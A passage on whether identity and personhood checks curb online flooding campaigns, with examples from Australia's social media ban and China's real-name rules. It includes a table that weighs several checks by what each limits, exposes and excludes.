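Checks also don't reliably keep determined people out. In an early survey after Australia banned children under 16 from social media, 85 percent of the children surveyed said they still used it. About a fifth had submitted a photo of their face and a tenth had used a government document. People who run flooding campaigns have more money and patience than teenagers, and they can buy or rent verified accounts. But a dissident who is afraid that a check will leave a record may stop posting.

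Identity checks are weakest against a government's own commentators. China has required real-name registration since at least 2012, and the officials in Zhanggong wrote their posts in the two years after that. They were real people with real documents, so they would have passed a check.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government office, would check once that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential, then give them one. They could use the credential to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name, and cryptography would keep the issuer and the websites from linking their accounts. Each website could still limit each person to one account.

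| Check | What it limits | What it can expose | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document for every account | Mass creation of fake accounts | The user's name, to the platform, its contractors and often the state | People without documents, and people who fear exposure |
| Personhood credential | More than one account per person | That the person holds a credential | Anyone to whom the issuer refuses one |
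| Rate limit without an identity check | Bursts from a single account | Nothing new | Witnesses who post many reports in a crisis |
| Random selection for a panel | Organised campaigns | The member's name, to the organisers | People missing from the population register |

Vesteinsson judges that current age-checking methods cannot prevent the privacy risks of large-scale use, and calls for more research. Until better methods exist, it makes sense to match the check to the purpose. An office that counts how many residents support a plan needs to confirm that they are residents, but a newspaper does not need to identify people who send it tips, and a website's owner does not need to identify people who only want to read it.

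Personhood credentials would still depend on the issuer. A government could refuse one to a critic and issue thousands to its own commentators, and the cryptography that protects users' privacy would make the extra credentials hard to spot.
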